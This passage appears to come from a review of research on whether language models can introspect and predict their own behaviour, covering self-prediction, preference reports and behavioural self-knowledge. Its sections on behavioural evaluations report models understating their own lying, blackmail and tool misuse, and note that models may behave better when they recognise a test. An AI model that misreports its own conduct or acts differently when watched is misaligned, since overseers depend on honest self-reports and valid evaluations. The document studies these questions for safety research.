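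The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely they were to give answers other than their most likely one. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect prediction of the second letter is 70% "a" and 30% "e". The training data contained only each model's most likely answer, so it gave little direct information about such probabilities. But on questions about animals, training Llama on its own answers cut the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training a model on another model's answers cut it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

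### When the behaviour changes

A model that has merely memorised a description of itself should keep predicting its old behaviour after that behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7%. The results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

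In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect during training. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" and trained it to say whether and how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers took the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and never updated them. A penalty kept the model's answers close to the original ones, but some still changed.

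When the original and trained models called for different explanations, Qwen's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when the task was to judge people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63% when it was to decide whether to refuse a request. The effect depends on how the training is done, because without the penalty the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

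The explanations used for training don't have to describe the model being trained. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's explanations with those for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the two sets agreed on only 53% of examples. After this training, Qwen still described its own current behaviour better than Llama's, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. Training may mainly have taught Qwen how to answer this type of question, while the content of its answers came from its own internal states.

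### Simulating the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the second character of its continuation may first compute the continuation internally, say "Fuji", and then extract the "u". The same weights would then produce both the answer and the prediction, so a change in one would carry over to the other.

Guo and colleagues found some direct evidence for such a mechanism in Qwen. They copied activations at a chosen layer and word from the model's run on one question into its run on another, and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. The first model's explanations therefore seem to rely on many of the same internal states as its answers.

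Simulation would also explain why self-prediction fails for long answers. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their reply. A model can compute one word before it starts writing, but probably not a whole story. The training also did not consistently improve results on broader tests of self-knowledge, except on one task similar to those in training. The researchers concede that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what the model would answer can ask it.

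Singh and colleagues accept that simulation involves privileged access, since an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But they don't count it as introspection in the strong sense, because the "u" is a property of the word "Fuji" and the model can extract it without representing anything about its own representations. On this reading, Binder's models have self-knowledge only of what they can compute in a single step.

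Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, argue that some models can predict their behaviour further ahead. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it, without letting it reason, which option it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. If it had only simulated its immediate answers, its predictions would have been no closer than those answers.

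However, the researchers measured closeness with KL divergence, which heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an option that the model often chooses. A prediction can therefore score better than an immediate answer just by being less certain. They also report that models with no training in self-prediction predicted their own behaviour better, on average, than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This comparison is a weaker control than Binder's because the other models had no record of the target model's behaviour to learn from.

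### Preferences chosen at random

Predicting an answer is different from explaining what led to it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested explanations by giving GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that no one could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random from −100 to 100. The decision-maker always took the option with the higher score

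score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where *w* is the weight of an attribute and *x* is the option's value on it.

Suppose, considering only two attributes, that Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height. A condo with 0.9 for light and 0.5 for height scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with 0.6 for light and 0.1 for height scores 48 − 4 = 44, so he chooses the first.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. They then used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind the models' new choices. These estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely adopted the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' answers had a correlation with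 the weights estimated from their choices of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

The weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them using common sense. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, even though most people may prefer high ones. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, answered the same questions with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices, because they made no choices in the conversations where they reported the weights.

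Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on accurate reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For GPT-4o, the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 29%.

The training also helped with preferences the models already had. For 100 new decision-makers, whose choices had not appeared in any fine-tuning, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these weights weren't random, so common sense could help again. A model's choice of cereal for Jean Valjean depends on what it has learned about him and about cereal, and another model may well have learned the same things. Training on reports may have taught the models to turn this information into numbers more consistently. There was no cross-model control for this, so the gain shows that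 the reports became more accurate but doesn't establish privileged access.

Even for the random weights, the models may be recalling stored facts. While learning to choose condos as Macbeth would, a model might also store the equivalent of "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and retrieve it when asked. Its report would then be accurate even though the model had not observed how it makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues accept that when fine-tuning created the preferences, it may also have created a disposition to report the weights. Researchers could test this by altering the model's activations to change its choices, instead of training it on more examples. If the reports were stored facts, they might not change with the choices.

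Singh and colleagues add that an outsider who samples the model's choices can also estimate the weights, as the researchers did. The model has privileged access only compared with someone who sees a single conversation.

### Habits that nobody described

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to have broad tendencies, such as taking or avoiding risks. The training examples showed the behaviour without describing it, but the models could describe it afterwards. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained to write insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

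These models were not trained to describe themselves, so their self-reports came from whatever the training examples had changed. The models may have access to their new tendency or, as Plunkett and colleagues point out, training them to take risks may also have made them more likely to call themselves risk-seeking.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind, was enough to produce the self-descriptions. A steering vector, which is one fixed pattern added to the hidden states, could reproduce the full effect. Because the vector is the same for every question, it could push the model towards both risky choices and words about risk. The model could then describe its choices correctly without examining them.

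### Explaining its own computations

Other researchers have trained models to describe what happens inside them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used three tasks:

- describing which inputs activate a feature, meaning a pattern in the hidden states that responds to something recognisable, such as city names
- predicting how the output changes when researchers replace some of the model's activations
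- predicting how the answer changes without a hint, the task that Guo and colleagues later used

One hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so better than another model trained to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists this among the field's core hypotheses.

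Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the outcome of replacing its activations 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task. When predicting the effect of removing a hint, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% and 8.9% on the two tasks. These models are small, so this kind of privileged access doesn't require a frontier model.

The feature descriptions suggest that a model's similarity to the target model matters more than whether it is the target model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features. For the same features, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 70.3.

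The much larger Llama-3.1-70B needed a conversion step because its hidden states have a different size. It scored 63.9 when the conversion started from random values and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the conversion to match the two models' activations. Singh and colleagues argue that a model's advantage over an outsider in such experiments follows from the architecture, because the model already works in its own internal format, which the outsider has to learn to translate.

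The same could be true of predicting behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models were better at predicting models more similar to them, but had no further advantage in predicting themselves. It concludes that models have privileged access to their own learned concepts, but that self-prediction doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of how they process information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also controls for the similarity between two models' internal predictions, which Binder and colleagues did not do.

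### Nine kinds of question

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a much wider range of predictions and found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. Many of its questions are about the effect of editing a prompt. In one example, adding a misleading statement to a simple mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

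Accuracy alone can be misleading on such tasks. If edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, it can score 0.95 by always replying "no flip", without knowing anything about individual prompts. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate a skill score:

skill = score − score of the best predictor that knows only the base rates.

This simple predictor always gives the more common answer to yes-or-no questions and the average for questions about probabilities. In the example, a model that always predicts "no flip" has a skill of 0, and one that is right 97% of the time has a skill of 0.02. If edits changed the answer half the time, a model with a score of 0.75 would have a skill of 0.25.

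The last column of the table shows the most skill a perfect predictor could have, calculated from the scoring rules.

| Task | What the model must do | Upper limit on skill |
|---|---|---|
| Flip decision | Say whether an edit will change its answer | 0.50 |
| Flip rate | Estimate how likely the edit is to change its answer | 0.25 |
| Self-accuracy | Estimate how likely it is to answer correctly | 0.25 |
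| Confidence recall | Recall its confidence in an answer | 0.25 |
| Feature rate | Estimate how often its output will have some feature | 0.25 |
| Perturbation choice | Pick which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | 0.67 |
| Component attribution | Pick which of three parts of the prompt matters most | 0.67 |
| Output prediction | Predict its full output | 1.00 |
| Edit proposal | Write an edit that would change its answer | 1.00 |

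The limits for probabilities are low because the score is 1 minus the squared error. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. This prediction scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 0.48. Always stating the average gives an expected score of 1 minus the variance. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so this expected score is at least 0.75.

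DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at 0.147. Zeng and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 1, but the limits in the table average 0.54. The models' predictions are still poor, though not as poor as a comparison with 1 suggests.

### Training with rewards

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve these predictions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Another model proposed edits to prompts from about 100 datasets, and the target model's own answers showed what each edit did. The reward was the task score plus 0.5 for a reply in the correct format. Training on all the tasks together improved all three models' average skill on datasets they had not trained on.

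The size of the gain varied. Qwen's average skill rose only from 0.108 to 0.120, while Llama's rose from −0.007 to 0.070 after training on flip rates alone. Some of the improvement could come from better formatting, since the benchmark assigns the lowest possible score to replies it cannot parse.

Training Llama on one task often helped with others, but how much it helped depended on the training task. The researchers also trained models on a harder task, predicting how an edit would change a judge's rating of a long conversation. This improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the main benchmark but made Qwen worse.

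Supervised fine-tuning on flip rates did more harm. It lowered Llama's average skill to −0.069 and Qwen's to −0.019, partly because Llama produced gibberish on unfamiliar tasks. When Zeng and colleagues asked the models that Li and colleagues had trained to predict the effect of hints to predict their full output instead, their skill was about −0.38, well below that of the simple predictor. Success at one kind of self-prediction therefore doesn't always carry over to another.

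As a control, Zeng and colleagues asked models trained on flip rates to predict one another's behaviour. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. The exception was Qwen and GPT-OSS, where self-prediction did have an advantage. They conclude that success depends at least as much on a model's general ability as on whether it is predicting its own behaviour.

Another experiment tested whether the reports were useful. The target model described its own likely weaknesses before an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour from it. The auditor was sometimes more successful with these descriptions, but the differences were small and typically within the margin of error.

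### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Binder's main questions concern short answers on which models differ for no particular reason, such as which country to name next. The model can compute such a choice in one step, while an outsider can't work it out. Flip rates instead summarise many complete answers, some long, and a sensible outsider can often judge whether a misleading hint will work.

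Binder and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction on a question closer to Zeng's: whether a model would change its answer when the user said "Are you sure?" or gave a similar push. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 76.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* reported a tie too.

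Li and colleagues' test with hints seems to be an exception, since Qwen predicted its own changes far better than Llama did. But the model only had to give the letter of the option it would choose without the hint, which it could do by simulating its answer, as in Binder's main experiment. Reasoning may also matter. Binder's models had to reply immediately, while the published examples from Zeng's benchmark include a line of written reasoning before each prediction. Reasoning in words about the effect of an edit makes privileged access less necessary, both for the model and for an outsider predicting its behaviour.

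The models also differ in strength. In Zeng's cross-model comparisons, the trained models have 8 to 20 billion weights, whereas Binder's clear results came from Llama 70B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage, perhaps because it was too weak to compute an answer and a property of that answer in one step. Li and colleagues found that small models can have an advantage on some tasks, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model has one. As in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, Qwen's greater strength could hide a small advantage for self-prediction.

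Training also differed. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 correct predictions. Zeng and colleagues' training set for Llama had 1,088 to 1,275 examples per task, and the rewards could reinforce only predictions Llama already made, as with refusals and stated confidence. A weak form of privileged access might need more direct training before it affects the replies. No one has trained the same models on the same tasks with both methods and compared their advantage in predicting themselves, so we can't say how much the difference in training matters.

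Binder and colleagues' control is strong in one respect, because the outsider learned from as many of the target's answers as the target did. But GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and differ in many ways. If a close relative of Llama could predict it equally well, as Llama-3-8B could describe Llama-3.1-8B's features, Llama's advantage over GPT-4o would come from similarity. A developer could then get equally good predictions from an earlier version of the same model, without relying on the model's reports about itself.

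## Whether a model's description of itself fits that model or AI in general

Developers often want to know how a model tends to behave in situations that are expensive to test, such as how often it would lie under pressure. They could ask it, but its answer may reflect only general knowledge of AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar, whose pushback test and generic-subject control appeared in the first section, tried to separate this general knowledge from what models know about themselves.

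### Nine behaviours

They used nine public evaluations. One measures accuracy on MMLU, and the others measure behaviour such as demographic bias, giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and blackmail. Each evaluation has several conditions, and each model has a measured rate in every condition. In the airline evaluation, for instance, the model acts as a customer service agent while a simulated user keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids, and the rate is how often the model complies.

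The twelve entries come from six companies. Six are small and mid-sized models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-nano. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested without reasoning and with low reasoning effort. Each model predicted its rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0, even if that rate is right on average.

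Measured rates contain chance errors, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling. Suppose a model's true rates of giving in average 30% across subjects, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and researchers measure each rate with 20 questions. Chance then adds errors of about 10 points, and the ceiling is about 0.84. Blandfort and Pawar dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the measurements were too noisy or the model never misbehaved.

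Models also can't show self-knowledge if they all behave alike. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to a model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. This is an upper limit on what a model could report about itself, since some of the difference may be beyond its reach, and it depends on which models are in the group.

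### The same question about AI in general

The table shows the average correlations for each type of prompt. In the last column, the first and third rows use the average of what the other models said about themselves. The middle row uses predictions by Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same history as the model being predicted.

| Information in the prompt | Asked about itself | Asked about "capable AI agents in general" | Other models |
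|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself gave no advantage over asking it about AI in general. With the exact items, the difference was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03).

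The other models' lead in the last column is partly an artefact of averaging. Averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors, so the average of other models' answers should beat a single model's answers even if no model has special knowledge. A fairer comparison is how well one model's answers fit its own behaviour and that of other models. The correlations were +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

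Claude Sonnet 4 could also be better than the smaller models at reading a record, so the researchers had each of six models read its own record and those of the other five. The average correlation was +0.24 when models read their own records and +0.25 when they read the others'. A record of a model's past behaviour is therefore useful, but just as useful to other models as to the model itself.

The original generic question also differed from the personal one by having an extra preamble and asking about 100 agents in the same situation, while the description still addressed the model as "you". When the researchers rewrote the description in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question, the two questions scored +0.07 and +0.06 without the items, and +0.37 and +0.38 with them. The generic question's apparent lead on bare descriptions disappeared, but the personal question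 still had no advantage. These tests used the six smaller models and the questions reserved for tuning, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

### Where there was something to know

The results behind these averages differ widely between evaluations. The next table gives the specific share, where reported, and the correlations when the prompt contained the exact items. The last column shows how well the other models' measured behaviour predicted the model's own.

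| Evaluation | Specific share | About itself | About AI in general | Other models' answers | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for extra points | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Giving in to pushback | intermediate | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Lying under pressure | intermediate | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
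| Misusing tools under pressure | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Airline: handing over to a human | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Airline: breaking policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting a person die | not given | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 | +0.30 |

For MMLU accuracy, a tie is weak evidence about self-knowledge because nearly all the models do poorly on the same subjects. The airline evaluations should be a better test because models differ greatly there. In both evaluations, the personal question does better than the generic one by about 0.20. But the other models' answers about themselves do as well as the model's own, or better, so this isn't good evidence of self-knowledge. There were also only seven conditions per model, and with so few, the correlation between two unrelated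 sets of numbers is typically about 0.4 away from zero.

On the tool misuse evaluation, the personal question does much worse than the generic one because models tend to deny that they would ever misuse tools. Without that evaluation, both questions average about +0.26.

When the six smaller models saw MMLU questions and predicted the scores of models identified by name, they predicted their own scores much better (+0.41) than those of the others (+0.21). But their predictions about other models also fitted the predictor's own scores (+0.28) better than the named model's. Seeing the questions apparently made each model start working out the answers, which influenced its prediction whichever model was named. This is a kind of privileged information, much like the simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed, but the models used it without distinguishing themselves from others. Their advantage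 in predicting their own scores didn't reappear in the final test.

### The flattering shift

Models predict less misbehaviour when a question asks about "you" than when it asks about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 0.15 lower when they saw only a description, and 0.09 lower when they saw the items. For MMLU accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

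The shift measures how much more flattering models' answers are about themselves than about AI in general, but the general answer isn't always closer to the truth. Given a description and asked how often they would choose a wrong answer for extra points, models were 0.02 too low about themselves and 0.31 too high about AI in general. This evaluation had the largest shift of the six. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was slightly smaller when models were asked about themselves (0.25 against 0.27). Asking about AI in general removes much of the overall understatement, but it doesn't make individual estimates more accurate.

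Part of the shift comes from answers of exactly zero, which in the tests of different wordings made up 72% of the models' answers about themselves and 49% of their answers about AI in general. When asked what it would do, a model often gave a policy ("I would not"), but the same model estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant.

The models might have had self-knowledge that they did not report, so the researchers tried to make admission easier. In one method, borrowed from surveys on sensitive subjects, a model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in. Comparing the numbers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate without a direct admission. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. Asking in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, produced a correlation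 of about 0.47 on tool misuse, but for only one model. Describing the test more precisely made the predictions worse. When the prompt explained that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, the average rate predicted by one Gemini model fell from 0.75 to zero.

### Training on a behavioural record

Perhaps models lack this knowledge because nobody trains them to have it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, using yes-or-no questions that Anthropic had generated with language models. The tendency they chose, which varies from model to model, is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". A model that endorses a behaviour 70% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second has a gap of 20 points.

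Each training prompt showed a few sample questions and asked how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer with yes. The target was the model's measured rate of yes answers. The table shows how well the models then predicted the gap on 40 kinds of question left out of training.

| | Before training | After training, against new behaviour | After training, against old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
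|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

Three of the four models became much better at predicting themselves, and Qwen became somewhat better. But training also changed their behaviour, so the record they had learned from was out of date by the end of training. Training a model again on its new behaviour could change that behaviour too. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem, because training succeeds fully only if the model's behaviour afterwards matches what it has just learned to say.

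They write that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. By their figures, that description fits Qwen better, because Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour, while Llama's matched its new behaviour better. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to explain their answers, so a model's self-description can sometimes keep up with changes caused by training. However, there was no second model trained on the same records, so these gains don't show privileged access.

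The gains were limited to areas close to what the models had been trained on. On the main evaluations, the average correlation for descriptions alone rose from +0.03 to +0.07 for Gemma and from +0.06 to +0.08 for Llama. Gemma improved a great deal on demographic bias, from 0.00 to +0.41, partly because its behaviour became more like that of other models and so easier for anyone to predict.

Training a model to predict single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done, didn't carry over to general tendencies either. Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its correlation on the behavioural evaluations rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2% and the correlation from +0.13 to +0.20.

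Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model computes its next answer internally, so training only has to teach it to report that answer. They also hypothesise that a model never computes in one place how often it does something across many situations, so training can at most add a memorised fact about that rate. Plunkett and colleagues' models could report preferences that governed many choices without being trained to report them, but those reports may also have come from stored facts, which would be consistent with the hypothesis.

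### Two earlier tests of privileged access

A model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tested this with 21 open-weight models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, trained in the same way from different random starting values.

The researchers used pairs of sentences that differed in a single feature, which made one grammatical and the other not. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model gives to each sentence. For the prompted measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences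 better than they match those of a very similar model.

On the 294 pairs where models disagreed enough for a difference to show, a model's prompted preferences fitted its own direct preferences no better than they fitted those of a nearly identical model. After the researchers allowed for similarity between models, the match was slightly worse than expected. They also found no advantage when models chose the next word of a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no correct continuation for all the models to agree on.

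This test differs from Binder and colleagues' because the models were not trained to predict themselves, and Binder's models had needed that training. It also had limited power, since the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25 for any pair of models. The prompted answers seem to draw on different knowledge from the probabilities, so the models predict themselves only weakly, and any advantage over predicting other models would be hard to detect.

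The other early test is the sampling temperature test from the first section. It is a response to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, in which Comşa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection. Under this definition, a model introspects if it correctly describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. A model that infers its temperature from a sentence it wrote would therefore count as introspecting.

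*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* argues that, on this definition, a patient who reads her own thermometer would count as introspecting. The paper instead requires a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In its experiments, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and neither was that of the outside models that tied with them in the first section.

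A language model doesn't receive its temperature as an input, because the setting is applied only after the model has computed its probabilities. It could still estimate the temperature better than an outsider by detecting words in the text to which it had assigned low probability. The models didn't appear to use this clue, but their failure is only weak evidence about whether models can describe states that directly affect their computations.

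### Which model it is and how capable

Some facts about a model would be hard for it to know at all. In *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026), a set of quick experiments, the latest Claude and OpenAI models guessed which model they were without the system prompt that would normally tell them. They identified the right family, such as Claude, but not their tier or version. This is unsurprising, because text written before a model's release can't describe it. Training can also supply the wrong identity. *Some models don't identify with their official name* points out that almost all early assistants called themselves ChatGPT, and that training on another model's outputs can pass on its identity.

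Models also seem unable to recognise their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely above chance. The models tended to name GPT or Claude instead, apparently because they associated good writing with well-known systems.

How a model talks about itself depends on the format of the prompt. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with up to 9 billion weights. The models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" with the usual chat format and more phrases such as "I feel" without it, although their weights did not change.

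Asking a model about its ability tests self-knowledge better than asking for its version number, because the model has solved many problems during training. Yet Variengien found that recent models underestimate themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a leading model judged itself by what it had read about the leading models of a year earlier, its estimate would be about 14 points too low.

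Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test their own abilities. The models barely changed their estimates, and when they did, it was mostly because they inferred from the end date of their training data that they must be a model released later. This suggests that their self-descriptions come mainly from text about earlier systems.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

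By contrast, models usually overestimate their ability when they face a particular task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before trying it. All of them were overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

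The two findings may be compatible, although the studies used different models and measures. Blandfort and Pawar found both errors in the same models, which on average underestimated their MMLU accuracy by 8 points when given a description of the test and overestimated it by 7 points when shown the questions. A general question may lead models to draw on descriptions of older AI systems, while a specific problem may look solvable to them.

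In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to solve a coding problem. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The researchers chose problems so that the model could solve half of them, so a model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it had only raised its standard for accepting. That is enough to make money if a model can already tell good contracts from bad ones to some degree. On the usual bell-curve assumption, a model with an AUROC of 0.65 that accepts the more promising half would earn about 11 cents per contract, compared with 50 cents for perfect foresight. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident, accepted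 nearly as many contracts as before and made almost nothing. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came from errors in those probabilities.

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps. After each step, the models estimated their chance of success. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as the work progressed. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail, but the gap later narrowed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

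These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better. The experiments also don't control for how hard a task looks in general. In Blandfort and Pawar's MMLU test, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's accuracy better than its own answers did, so the models in Barkan's study may have been recognising which problems are generally hard.

### How much room the null results leave

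These studies may have missed a small effect of self-knowledge, an objection that is strongest for the largest models. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, frontier models' descriptions of themselves beat those of smaller models by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Across the twelve entries, more capable models tended to describe themselves better (a correlation of 0.48), but chance could easily produce this with so few models. Blandfort and Pawar had planned to claim that scale makes no meaningful difference, but weakened the claim when the interval proved too wide.

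The comparison between the personal and generic questions leaves room for a smaller effect, since the upper end of its interval is 0.03. The researchers also ran a more direct test. A model with self-knowledge should raise its estimate for itself, relative to AI in general, in the conditions where it misbehaves more than other models. In four versions of this test, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and no interval went above 0.13.

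One result is more favourable to self-knowledge. When models saw the exact items, their answers correlated at +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20) with the part of their behaviour that other models' behaviour couldn't predict. This could reflect a small amount of self-knowledge, but a model could also achieve this correlation by reading the items carefully, without any information about itself.

The evaluations are public, so models may have read about them. That should make it easier for models to predict their behaviour on these tests, which makes the poor results more telling. But a model that recognises a test may also behave better than it normally would, so an accurate description of its ordinary behaviour could still score badly. Another problem is that the safest frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, never misbehaved in the blackmail evaluation, which left no variation for them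 to predict.

More reasoning might also help, since the frontier models used little or none. With low-effort reasoning, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by 0.06 and 0.19 at predicting themselves from the items. But they improved more, by 0.26 and 0.28, when answering about AI in general, so the reasoning seems to have made them better at judging the situations.

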